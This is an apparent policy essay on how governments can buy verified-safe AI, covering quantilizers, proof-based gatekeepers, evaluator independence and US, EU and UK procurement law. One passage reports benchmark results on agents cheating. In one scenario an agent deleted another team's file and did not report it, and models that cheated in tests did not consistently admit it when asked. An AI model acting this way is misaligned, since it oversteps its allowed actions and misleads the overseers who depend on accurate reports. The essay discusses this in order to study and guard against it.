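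A buyer also has to verify the base distribution, because the guarantee is relative to it. A few hundred old plans are too few to serve as that distribution, so the supplier would probably train a model to imitate the dispatchers. If that model produces some dangerous kind of plan ten times as often as the dispatchers do, the harm from such plans can be ten times the agency's calculated limit. A supplier whose pay depends on fuel savings would have a reason to bias the model towards plans that use less fuel. The agency can compare a few thousand generated plans with real ones, but that sample is too small to show whether a plan that should appear once in a million weeks appears more often. Having the dispatchers draw up all the plans themselves would avoid the problem, but it would also remove most of the need for the tool.

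The sampling needs checking too, although here a proof is possible. If the software draws 100 plans from the base distribution and picks one at random from the best five, the limit for q = 0.05 applies exactly. If it draws 10,000 and returns the single best, the only limit is 10,000 times the base harm, or $2 million per plan. Users can also raise the limit without changing the software. A dispatcher who asks for ten plans and uses the cheapest raises it from $4,000 to as much as $40,000. The contract should therefore require a log of every draw, and the agency might supply the random numbers itself.

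A quantilizer can be combined with the gate. If 80 percent of the dispatchers' plans pass the gate and the tool quantilizes among those, the multiplier rises from 20 to 25, and the limit rises from $4,000 to $5,000. That seems a small increase to accept in exchange for ruling out every plan that breaks a written limit.

Repeated use is a more serious problem. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. When the total harm is the sum of the harm from each week's plan, the multiplier stays at 20. But two plans can be harmless separately and dangerous together, for instance if both leave the spare crews at the same distant airfield. If the tool chooses the plans separately, such a combination can be 400 times as likely as under the base distribution. The agency could require the tool to quantilize several weeks as one plan, which brings the multiplier for those weeks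 back to 20 but makes the base distribution harder to build.

Quantilizing is also the right choice only under certain assumptions. *when to use quantilization* covers three cases. If hidden effects can only be bad, with no limit on how bad, a quantilizer gives the best available guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit but hidden benefits do not, the system might as well take the highest-scoring action. If hidden effects can be extremely good or extremely bad, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee, because a quantilizer may keep the bad effects and lose the good ones that offset them. Dispatchers may do some hidden good, such as leaving an aircraft free for emergencies. An agency that knows of such habits should put them in the specification before it asks for cheaper plans.

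The same essay explains why a simpler safeguard, subtracting a penalty for unusual plans and then choosing the plan with the best score, gives no comparable guarantee. This method still tends to settle on one plan, which may contain all the hidden harm. Randomizing avoids this but gives up some performance. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies systems whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, finds that a quantilizing system may have to give up a lot of observed reward, although its true reward may often be greater. An agency comparing offers would see the lost performance in the fuel bill but would find the benefit much harder to measure.

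### What a government can buy in 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme gives some idea of how close such guarantees are to being products. It originally planned to fund a dedicated team to train AI models to use its proof tools, but it cancelled the competition for that funding shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and seemed likely to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, so ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. The cancellation freed the £18 million for the tools.

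The programme concentrates on making society more resilient because timely international agreement on verified gatekeepers is now less likely. A government that wants gatekeepers soon would therefore have to ask for them when it buys AI or require them in its own law.

Cybersecurity is the programme's first application, and there is some evidence that proof works there. Ammann cites HACMS, a U.S. military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One component was seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. Historically, the effort of proving software correct has scaled poorly with the software's size, and ARIA is betting that AI can reduce that effort. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between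 power grids, water systems and air traffic control centres. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its tools will be open source by default, so suppliers in other countries could use them.

An agency buying in 2026 could reasonably ask for a guarantee on a firewall, a cryptographic library or an automatic controller with a well-understood job. A guarantee on the scheduler's gate also seems feasible, since most of its rules are arithmetic on weights, hours and fuel. The cap on breaches caused by weather and delays is harder to prove. For a first contract, the agency might accept a statistical estimate for the cap and require proof for the rest.

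For a general language model, a buyer can get test results and expert judgements. Like a certificate, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out an argument that a reader can examine, in numbered claims. But the claims are matters of degree. It describes severe misalignment that is unknown and present throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". No program can check whether the evidence is good enough for "somewhat likely", and a contract could not easily define that standard.

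In October, three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not have the level of access that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. A buyer who relied on this review would still be relying on Anthropic's own account of the evidence.

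Tests give more exact figures, but about narrower questions. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks, in December 2026. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios and that the company runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

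Differences that large should influence a purchase, and they show why an agency needs a result for the exact model it is buying. Gray Swan's reports on two of Google's Gemini 4 models, dated six days apart in November, give cheating rates of 8.0 and 18.6 percent. But even an excellent score on 25 scenarios could not support a limit such as 1 in 100,000, and nobody knows how closely the scenarios resemble an agency's own work. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but buyers have to rely on the company's description of what they measure.

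An agency cannot verify a model's behaviour by asking the model what it did. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models that had attempted to cheat in its tests whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 9.1 to 14.1 percent for four of the models, over 475 runs each. AISI acknowledges that some of the models may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, a contract should rely on logs that the model cannot edit.

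### Doubts about proof, and the replies

Cryptography is a discouraging precedent for proving AI safe. Cryptographers have been proving systems secure for decades, and they still sometimes find that a proof contains a mistake or that the formal definition of "secure" left out a real attack. For most uses of AI, "safe" is harder to define than "secure". Supporters of formal methods can rightly reply that a written definition improves with use, since every later buyer benefits when someone finds and closes a gap, but the first buyer may discover that gap through an accident. I would worry more about this in open-ended uses than in flight scheduling, where people have long recorded accidents and refined limits.

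Another doubt is that safety depends partly on the people and institutions around a system. An AI that assists a biology laboratory should refuse to help make a dangerous pathogen but should help with research into vaccines against it. The two may involve the same experiments, and the difference may lie in who is asking and what they do next. Nobody has shown how to write a specification that separates them. The usual reply is that proof should be combined with testing and other methods, each used where it works best. This is sensible, but it means that a proof would be only part of the evidence that a general assistant is safe.

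There is also the technical objection that large neural networks are too complicated to prove much about. A common method tracks the range of values each step of a calculation could produce, but the ranges can grow much too wide. Suppose a number is known only to lie between 0 and 1, and the calculation subtracts it from itself. The answer is always 0, but a simple version of the method treats the two copies as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Over billions of steps, such errors can make the final range useless. Better methods track how the values are related, but they are still far from handling a modern language model.

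Supporters can avoid this problem by proving something about the network's output rather than the network itself, as the scheduler's gate does. This approach is convincing when the output is a plan, a program or a machine setting. It is much less convincing when the output is advice, because the result then depends on how a person responds.

If AI writes the proofs, a buyer may also wonder whether to trust them. Dalrymple argues in the ARIA interview that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than an ordinary software test, because a proof has to cover every case and a test covers only some. But an unreliable AI could make the specification slightly too weak, and the checker would not detect this. Ammann accepts that the programme's gains from AI still depend on how aligned and reliable the systems are. An agency can use AI to draft a specification, but people who understand the work should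 review it line by line.

### Who would do the testing

The agency could run a proof checker itself, but it would need outside experts to review the world model and, for a general model, a laboratory to test behaviour. Laboratories normally earn accreditation for carrying out a recognized method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. Accrediting more laboratories would not help much with that risk until researchers agree on what the laboratories should do. It could help sooner with narrower questions, such as whether a gate enforces limits on crew rest.

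The existing evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic could veto or redact the October review, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Redactions on that scale are not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, with exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

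*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with the stricter rules for accountants, who generally could not audit someone they had lived with. The comparison is fair if METR's reports are meant as audits. They can still be useful as expert opinions, especially since METR discloses when a company had the right to redact them.

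A purchaser could fix some of this by contract. It could choose and pay the evaluator, make access a condition of delivery, and receive the full findings in confidence even if the public version is redacted. A company that sells scheduling software and wants the agency's business would probably accept these terms. A leading model developer might refuse them, since federal contracts are a small part of its revenue.

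The best-known evaluators concentrate on the most advanced general models, so an agency buying the scheduling company's tool would have to find its own reviewers. Several agencies that buy similar tools could share them. An agency could also publish its specification and offer a prize to anyone who finds a plan that passes the gate but that an experienced dispatcher would refuse to fly. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million to people who find ways around AI safeguards, and its competition in November 2026 drew 4,508 participants, 1,179 of whom succeeded at least once.

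## Whether procurement law allows a government to pay more for safety

U.S. law lets an agency pay more for a verified tool, and no rule caps the premium at a fixed percentage. The agency has to tell bidders in advance that safety evidence will count, and an official has to explain afterwards why the evidence was worth the higher price. The agency has less legal freedom if it excludes every supplier without a certificate, and even less if its real aim is to change what companies sell to other customers.

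### The rules in force in late 2026

The FAR Council is rewriting the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) under an April 2025 executive order. It first posted model text for each part, which agencies could adopt immediately through a class deviation, an authorized departure from the regulation for a whole class of contracts. Virtually all of them did, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). At GSA, for instance, Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, told contracting staff to follow the new text instead of the codified version on negotiated contracts, starting November 3, 2025.

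Formal rulemaking started in June 2026, when OMB (2026) announced the first of three releases of proposed rules. The September release covers the parts on commercial products and negotiated contracts, which matter most here. Comments on that release closed on October 19, and the Council gave no date for final rules. Until final rules are issued, most contracting officers use the deviation text.

The overhaul has changed less in this area than its name suggests. Much of the law on paying for quality comes from Congress, so the FAR Council can reword these rules but not repeal them. Koses lists the statutes on evaluation factors and contract awards among those the new text keeps.

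### Choosing the dearer offer

In a best-value tradeoff, the agency weighs price against quality and may choose an offer that is not the cheapest. Part 15 of the *FAR Overhaul* text requires that the "anticipated benefits" of the more expensive offer merit the additional cost. The test has hardly changed from the older wording in *Subpart 15.1*, which referred to "perceived benefits".

The solicitation must list every factor that will affect the award and state how important each one is. It must also state whether the non-price factors combined are significantly more important than price, about equally important, or significantly less important. Officials may judge offers only on the listed factors, so an agency that left safety evidence out of its solicitation would struggle to justify paying for it later. For the flight scheduler, the agency could list the strength of the safety evidence,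 the number of flights scheduled, past performance, and total yearly cost.

The last of these needs care, because the contract price leaves out the verified tool's extra flying costs:

| Yearly cost | Ordinary tool | Verified tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract price | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $2.6 million (26%) |
| Flying | $400.0 million | $402.0 million | $2.0 million (0.5%) |
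| Total | $410.0 million | $414.6 million | $4.6 million (1.1%) |

Counting flying costs makes the premium larger in dollars but much smaller as a percentage. Reporting only that the verified tool costs "about 1 percent more" would make the decision look easier than it is, because the agency would be paying $4.6 million a year for the certificate and whatever protection it provides against accidents and disruption. The total is still the right basis for comparison, since wasteful schedules can cancel out the savings from a tool with a low price.

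The official who makes the award must document the reasons, including the benefits that justify any extra cost. Part 15 does not require the official to quantify the tradeoff, which helps buyers of verified safety because few agencies could defend a dollar value for a lower chance of a rare crash. Saying only that verified AI is safer would be a weak explanation. A better one would name the limits that the certificate covers, describe past schedules that came close to breaking them, explain why tests of the ordinary tool could not give the same assurance, and state that the official considers the added assurance worth $4.6 million a year. An estimate of the accidents avoided would also strengthen the file.

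Two smaller provisions could affect the result. An agency may not mark a company up or down for having no relevant past performance, which gives a young company with a good proof some protection against established suppliers. But if the solicitation offers credit for exceeding a minimum, a contracting officer may suggest during negotiations that a bidder remove the extra and cut its price, and a supplier might then drop the certificate. An agency that wants the certificate should give it enough weight that dropping it would hurt a bid more than the lower price would help.

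### Buying at the lowest acceptable price

Under the lowest price technically acceptable method, the agency sets minimum requirements and takes the cheapest offer that meets them, giving no credit for exceeding them. If the flight agency did not make a certificate one of those requirements, the ordinary tool would win on price.

Congress has restricted the "lowest price technically acceptable" method because it can deny the government the benefits of paying for quality, as Crowell & Moring's *In the Land of the Disfavored* (2019) explains. Under section 880 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, a civilian agency may use the method only if it can describe its minimum requirements clearly and comprehensively and expects little or no value from an offer that exceeds them. Comparing the technical proposals must require little or no subjective judgment, and the agency must be highly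 confident that reviewing them all would not reveal anything else of value. It must also determine that the lowest price reflects the product's total cost, including operation and support, and the contracting officer must record why the method is justified. Agencies must avoid the method as far as practicable when they are mainly buying information technology or cybersecurity services.

These conditions fit the flight scheduler badly. An agency that cares about crashes would probably value an offer that went beyond its minimum, and evaluating a world model takes a lot of judgment. The total-cost condition is also a problem if "operation" includes the flights that the tool arranges, as it arguably does. Suppose a second supplier offers a certified tool for $11.6 million, but its schedules add 1 percent to the cost of flying. The total would be $415.6 million. Under the lowest-price method,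 the agency would choose this tool over the $12.6 million one, saving $1 million on the contract but spending $2 million more on flying.

Section 880 does not cover the Defense Department. Congress had already set similar conditions for that department, including one on life-cycle costs, in the fiscal 2017 authorization act. The department also has its own supplement to the overhauled Part 15, issued as a class deviation in Tenaglia's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 15*.

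Making the certificate part of the minimum would reverse the result, because the ordinary tool would no longer be acceptable and the agency would buy the cheapest certified one. That would suit a mature market in which many suppliers can prove the same well-understood property and differ mainly in price. For now, the whole purchase would depend on a minimum that losing suppliers have a strong incentive to challenge.

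### Two other ways to structure the award

The overhaul added a method that gives quality almost as much weight as the lowest-price method gives price. The agency ranks the offers on everything except price, then awards the contract to the highest-ranked offer with a fair and reasonable price. Before using this method, the agency must decide that it would gain nothing from tradeoffs, and it must tell bidders in the solicitation that it will use the method.

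The method could favour verified safety, but it doesn't guarantee that the verified tool will rank first. An agency that gave more weight to fuel efficiency than to safety evidence might rank the ordinary tool higher. Even with the right weights, officials would have to decide what counts as a fair price for a product with few competitors. A price 26 percent above that of an ordinary tool is not necessarily unfair, because the two suppliers are selling different things. Still, the agency would give up the chance to accept a slightly weaker certificate at half the price.

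The new text also describes phased acquisitions, in which the agency makes separate awards for each stage of a complex or risky purchase. This may be the most useful change for verified-safe AI, because the agency could find out whether anyone can do the work before committing to a full system. It could pay three suppliers to draft a world model and a formal specification, then let the best continue to the gate and the proof. The agency would have to describe the phases in the solicitation, and any criteria for moving from one to the next.

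The flight agency's two offers would fare as follows:

| Method | Likely result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price, certificate optional | Ordinary tool wins | The proof earns no credit |
| Lowest price, certificate required | Cheapest certified tool wins | Legal limits on the method, and a likely protest |
| Best-value tradeoff | Either can win | An official must explain why $4.6 million a year is worth paying |
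| Highest technically rated | Verified tool wins if it ranks first and its price is fair | No tradeoff against price |

The best-value tradeoff seems like the right choice for a first purchase. It lets the agency pay for a certificate if a bidder offers a convincing one, and still buy a working tool if no bidder does.

### The preference for commercial products

Agencies must buy commercial products when they are available and meet the agencies' needs. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, agencies must also require their contractors to use commercial components as far as practicable. A seller of ordinary scheduling software could therefore argue that an agency should not commission custom software.

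In *Palantir USG v. United States* (2018), a federal appeals court ruled against the Army, which had planned to pay for the development of an intelligence system without properly determining whether commercial products could meet its needs. Palantir already sold a product that it believed could do the job. An agency that wants a verified scheduler should likewise check whether commercial products would meet its needs and record what it finds. If the agency has a real need for assurance that a scheduler respects the limits on crew rest and fuel, and no available product provides it, the preference for commercial products does not force the agency to buy one.

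A verified tool can be a commercial product, so the agency can buy it under the commercial rules if the supplier also offers it to airlines. The simplified version of those rules covers most purchases only up to $9 million, so even the ordinary tool, at $10 million a year, would need the fuller procedures.

Buying on commercial terms would create other difficulties, starting with disclosure. Under Part 12, agencies generally must not require a supplier to provide technical information about commercial software that it does not customarily give to the public. An agency that required the gate's code and the formal world model would be asking for that kind of information. The word "generally" allows some exceptions, but a cautious contracting officer would not want to rely on one for the central part of the purchase. The agency might do better to give credit to bidders that offer the material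 voluntarily, or to buy the certificate and supporting documents under a separate, noncommercial contract.

The other difficulty is that agencies normally pay a fixed price for commercial products and may not buy them with cost-reimbursement contracts, which pay a supplier's allowable costs as they arise. Because a supplier would bear the loss if a promised proof turned out to be twice as hard as expected, it would ask for a higher price at the start or promise less. If nobody has yet proved the property, a research contract would be a more sensible first step.

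Part 12 also directs agencies to rely on a commercial supplier's own quality assurance as far as practicable. The standard commercial contract terms still let the government inspect and test what the supplier delivers before accepting it, which could include running a proof checker.

### When a proof requirement is too restrictive

A mandatory certificate would exclude most of today's AI suppliers. Part 11 of the *FAR Overhaul* text allows restrictive provisions only to the extent that the agency needs them or the law authorizes them. This rule comes from a statute and is probably the most important legal limit on the proposal.

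Without further authority, an agency should justify shutting out a bidder only by its own needs. Keeping tired crews off the flight deck is plainly such a need for an agency that flies aircraft. Creating a market in which airlines and hospitals can later buy safer AI is not, because it benefits other people, though the agency may welcome that benefit. Congress could supply the authority, as it has for purchasing rules that favour American goods.

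Under Part 11, the agency should also describe its requirement in terms of functions and performance where it can, and avoid dictating a detailed design too early. For example, it could require that no released plan give a crew member less than ten hours' rest, with evidence that covers every possible plan. Requiring the supplier to use proof checker X would dictate a method instead, and if only one company could use that checker, the agency would have to show that no other product met its needs. According to Thompson Hine's *FAR Part 11*, the official guidance on the new text also warns against overly prescriptive specifications.

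Agencies must also use voluntary consensus standards, which private bodies write, instead of government-specific ones, unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. In aviation, the industry's standard for software on board aircraft, DO-178C, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. DO-333 doesn't cover a scheduling tool on the ground, and no comparable standard exists for an AI system's certificate, so the flight agency would have to write much of the requirement itself. It could borrow the parts of DO-333 that suppliers already understand.

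Part 11 lets an agency ask for more than the market can yet deliver by describing some performance levels as targets instead of minimums. For example, the agency could require proof for crew rest and takeoff weight, but make the cap of 1 in 100,000 on breaches caused by delays and weather a target. A supplier that could prove only 1 in 20,000 could then still compete.

### How a supplier would challenge the requirement

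A company that objects to a solicitation can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency of Congress that reviews disputes over federal contracts, but it must do so before the deadline for offers. If it waits until it has lost to complain that the proof requirement was unfair, GAO will normally dismiss the complaint as too late. A timely protest usually stops the agency from awarding the contract until GAO decides, which can take up to 100 days. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply. A company can also go to the Court of Federal Claims.

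Suppose the seller of the ordinary scheduling tool files a protest. It might point out that the agency has flown for years without a certificate, that human dispatchers review every plan, and that only one company seems able to produce the proof. GAO would then ask the agency to show that the requirement is reasonably necessary, with an explanation that holds up to logical scrutiny. The agency would need reasons for the particular limits it chose, but the requirement would not be unlawful merely because the protester could not meet it.

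The Forest Service lost a protest of this kind in *Global SuperTanker Services* (2017). It had sought firefighting aircraft that could drop between 3,000 and 5,000 gallons, which excluded a converted Boeing 747 that could carry more than three times the upper limit. GAO upheld the protest because the Forest Service, despite its expertise in firefighting, had not reasonably justified the limit. The flight agency could lose the same way if it demanded a cap of 1 in 100,000 and could not explain why 1 in 50,000 would be too dangerous.

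*Oracle America* (2018) had the opposite outcome. Oracle challenged the terms of a Defense Department cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and GAO found that the department had reasonable support for the terms Oracle said went beyond the department's needs. The Court of Federal Claims later upheld a requirement that bidders already have several data centres with a federal security authorization, which Oracle could not meet. An appeals court left the result in place in 2020. This is a fairly close precedent for requiring safety evidence before a supplier can compete, but a few large cloud companies already held the authorization, whereas a certificate for an AI scheduler might have no holders.

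When a requirement concerns national defence or human safety, GAO also lets an agency aim for the highest possible reliability and effectiveness, rather than merely reasonable results (*Vertol Systems*, 2004). This should help an agency justify requiring a proof that protects aircrews, but not a proof that a chatbot never gives an impolite answer.

The flight agency's best defence for requiring a proof would be that confirming the cap from experience would take more than 37 years, but it would still have to show that it needs such a low rate. It could strengthen its case by publishing a draft, asking suppliers what other evidence would give equal assurance, and changing the requirement if one of them had a good answer.

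A company that loses a tradeoff can argue instead that officials used a factor they had not announced, or that they never explained why the certificate was worth the money. GAO does not redo the evaluation, and it will not overturn an award just because the loser disagrees with the official's judgment, so an agency that documents its reasons is well protected.

Losing bidders may soon see more of the agency's reasons for an award. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes a proposed change under which a company that protests directly to the agency could receive a redacted copy of the award decision, for any type of procurement. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* adds that agencies would aim to resolve such protests within 35 days. Protests might increase at first because companies would find mistakes they would otherwise have missed, but officials would also have a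 motive to explain their decisions better if they expected competitors to read them.

### How far a president can go

An agency buying a scheduler for its own flights can require verified safety without an order from the White House. The president's authority matters when supporters want every agency to set that requirement, or want contracts to influence the rest of the industry.

The president's authority over procurement policy comes mainly from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets the president set policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act. The Act's stated purpose is an economical and efficient procurement system, and the main dispute is how closely an order must be connected to those goals.

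The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). To slow inflation, President Carter ordered companies with federal contracts worth more than $5 million to comply with wage and price guidelines that were voluntary for everyone else. Labour unions sued. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the guidelines and the government's interest in economical purchasing. The judges accepted that the government would sometimes have to turn away the lowest bidder, but they thought the president could reasonably expect savings elsewhere to outweigh the extra cost. They also warned that their decision did not write the president "a blank check".

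*Kahn* helps supporters of a first market for safe AI because it allows a president to accept higher costs on some contracts in return for lower costs overall. A president could argue that early federal purchases would bring more suppliers into the market, so that agencies would later pay less for verified tools and have fewer accidents. The argument would need evidence, and the government would have to benefit as a buyer. A safer product for private hospitals would not by itself make federal purchasing more economical.

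The contractor vaccine cases show where courts may limit a president's power to set contract terms. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to include COVID-19 safety terms in their contracts, which led to a vaccine requirement for many contractors' employees. The administration argued that healthy workers would miss fewer days and finish contracts more efficiently. Appeals courts in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled in 2022 and 2023 that the order exceeded, or probably exceeded, his authority. The judges worried that the government's theory seemed to have no limit, because almost anything that makes workers healthier could make them more productive. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in 2023 but vacated that decision after Biden ended the requirement and the case became moot, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

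The government can still use contracts to pursue broader policy after these rulings. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the vaccine mandate, upheld a $15 minimum wage for federal contractors, which it saw as a more ordinary regulation of the relationship between contractors and their employees. A president's contracting orders must also comply with other statutes. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the court that had decided *Kahn* struck down an order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because it conflicted with federal labour law.

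An order requiring agencies to demand proofs for AI that schedules aircraft would probably survive a legal challenge. The proof concerns the quality of the product the government is buying, and the government pays if a bad schedule damages an aircraft. An order denying contracts to any company that sells unverified AI to anyone would be much closer to the vaccine mandate, because it would govern conduct far outside the contract. An order requiring certificates for every AI product agencies buy, including tools that only summarize meetings, would fall between these two. The government would struggle to show that each of those proofs served economy, and agencies would still need to reconcile the requirement with the rule against unnecessary restrictions. An order limited to uses where failures are expensive would be easier to defend and probably more useful.

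### Rules in the EU, the UK and the WTO

Other governments apply similar principles. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds the United States, the EU and the UK among others, covers contracts above certain values for the agencies and purchases each party has listed. Article X forbids technical specifications that have the purpose or effect of creating unnecessary obstacles to international trade. Buyers should specify performance instead of design where appropriate, and should base their requirements on international standards where these exist. A proof requirement would be easier to defend if a foreign supplier could use any sound checker and any laboratory competent to review the world model. The agreement also has exceptions for measures necessary to protect public safety and human life, but a government cannot use them as a pretext for favouring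 its own companies.

EU law is particularly clear about costs that arise after the purchase. Under the 2014 public procurement directive, a buyer can choose the offer with the best ratio of price to quality or compare costs over a product's life cycle, including energy use. The criteria must be linked to the subject of the contract. A European agency could therefore count the verified scheduler's extra fuel and give points for the strength of its certificate, but not for the supplier's general policy on responsible AI. The European Commission planned a new Public Procurement Act for 2026, partly to simplify the rules and to allow a preference for European products in strategic sectors. The 2014 directive applies until new legislation replaces it.

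The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires buyers to choose the "most advantageous tender", where the previous law said "most economically advantageous". The change was meant to clarify that the cheapest offer need not win, although the old rules also allowed buyers to pay for quality. Award criteria must still relate to the contract, be clear and measurable, and be proportionate to the contract's complexity and cost. Buyers must also have regard to the importance of "maximising public benefit", which gives British officials a more explicit reason than American ones to consider effects beyond their own offices. But a supplier could still challenge a certificate requirement that had little to do with what the buyer was purchasing.

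## What U.S. federal AI purchasing rules ask for in 2026

Under U.S. federal rules on buying AI, agencies ask suppliers for documents, access for testing and notice of changes, but not for a proof that a system stays within stated limits. Several of the rules would still help an agency that wanted such a proof. The response to the newest contract clause shows how suppliers react when the government asks for something they don't already sell.

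### The April 2025 memoranda

OMB issued two memoranda on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

M-25-21 binds agencies, so it affects suppliers only through their contracts. Digital Government Hub's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* lists M-25-21's main requirements: a Chief AI Officer, a governance board, an AI strategy, and risk management for high-impact AI. For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, and ensure that people can intervene. If the agency cannot see the supplier's code or model, it may test the system by sending queries and observing the answers. This kind of testing is near the bottom of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers. Agencies can waive the requirements for a particular use when they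 can justify it, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

The flight scheduler would probably count as high-impact, because its plans would be the main basis for decisions that affect crews' lives. A proof about rest and fuel would be strong evidence for the impact assessment, but the agency could complete the assessment without one.

M-25-22, the purchasing memo, applies to solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and to older contracts when an agency extends them. A less noticed provision comes close to requiring verification. If an agency lets the supplier do the testing, it must, where practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. A certificate would easily meet this standard, since the agency can rerun the proof checker at any time. OMB also bars contract terms that stop an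 agency from sharing the supplier's test methods and results internally.

The memo also allows incentive payments. An agency could pay $10 million a year for the scheduler and a further $2.6 million once its own checker had accepted the certificate. OMB warns agencies to consider whether the measure they reward is tied to the outcome they want. The warning applies here because a supplier could earn the bonus by proving that the scheduler meets a specification that leaves out the dangerous cases.

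The memo does not cover intelligence agencies or AI used as a component of a national security system. The law counts most systems critical to military missions as national security systems but excludes routine business applications, including logistics, so a tool that schedules deliveries of spare parts would probably fall under the memo, while one that plans flights into a combat zone might not. Separate policies cover the exempt systems. One of them, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, is stricter than the memo and requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, plus realistic testing. "Verification" here has its ordinary engineering meaning of checking a system against its requirements, which may or may not include a proof.

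### A rule about political neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that are truth-seeking and politically neutral. OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), turned the order into contract requirements that December. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

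Every solicitation for a language model must now request four things from the supplier:

- its acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, the system or the data, which often describes training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more than the basic material can ask about safety filters, bias tests and any changes other companies have made to the model. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. Big developers already publish most of the basic material, so complying costs them little.

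The memo's requirements are modest for its subject. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memo bans no particular model and requires only that suppliers provide information. Hickok (2026), in a critique for Lawfare, objects that the memo lets suppliers evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts too little scrutiny. OMB does tell agencies to amend those contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The objection to self-evaluation is harder to answer, because a supplier's own bias score is only as reliable as the test behind it, and the agency may have no practical way to repeat that test.

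Supporters of verified safety could use the White House's method. The White House required agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, less than eight months after an executive order and without a new statute. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter telling its own buyers how to apply the memo. OMB also wants agencies to call the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the supplier refuses to fix a violation. A memo on safety could tell agencies to make safety certificates material in the same way.

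A footnote already allows agencies to consider suppliers' disclosures more broadly when comparing offers, as long as the solicitation lists the relevant factors. An agency buying a language model could therefore give credit for the safety evidence in a system card (the developer's published description of a system and its tests).

M-26-04 is a limited precedent for requiring verified-safe AI. Nobody can write a definition of neutrality that a program could check, so OMB asked for documents instead. A safety memo written the same way would also produce documents rather than safety claims that a program could check. M-26-04 automatically applies only to language models, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

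### Defence law and access before release

Congress has used the annual defence authorization acts to address AI security. The act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop security requirements for companies that build or host AI for it, and to write them into its acquisition rules. The requirements are to address tampering, theft and weaknesses in the supply chain. They protect the AI from attackers but do not make its decisions safe, so a scheduler could satisfy all of them and still assign an exhausted crew. A certificate still depends partly on these measures, since an intruder who can alter the gate, or the computer that checks its fingerprint, can defeat a valid proof.

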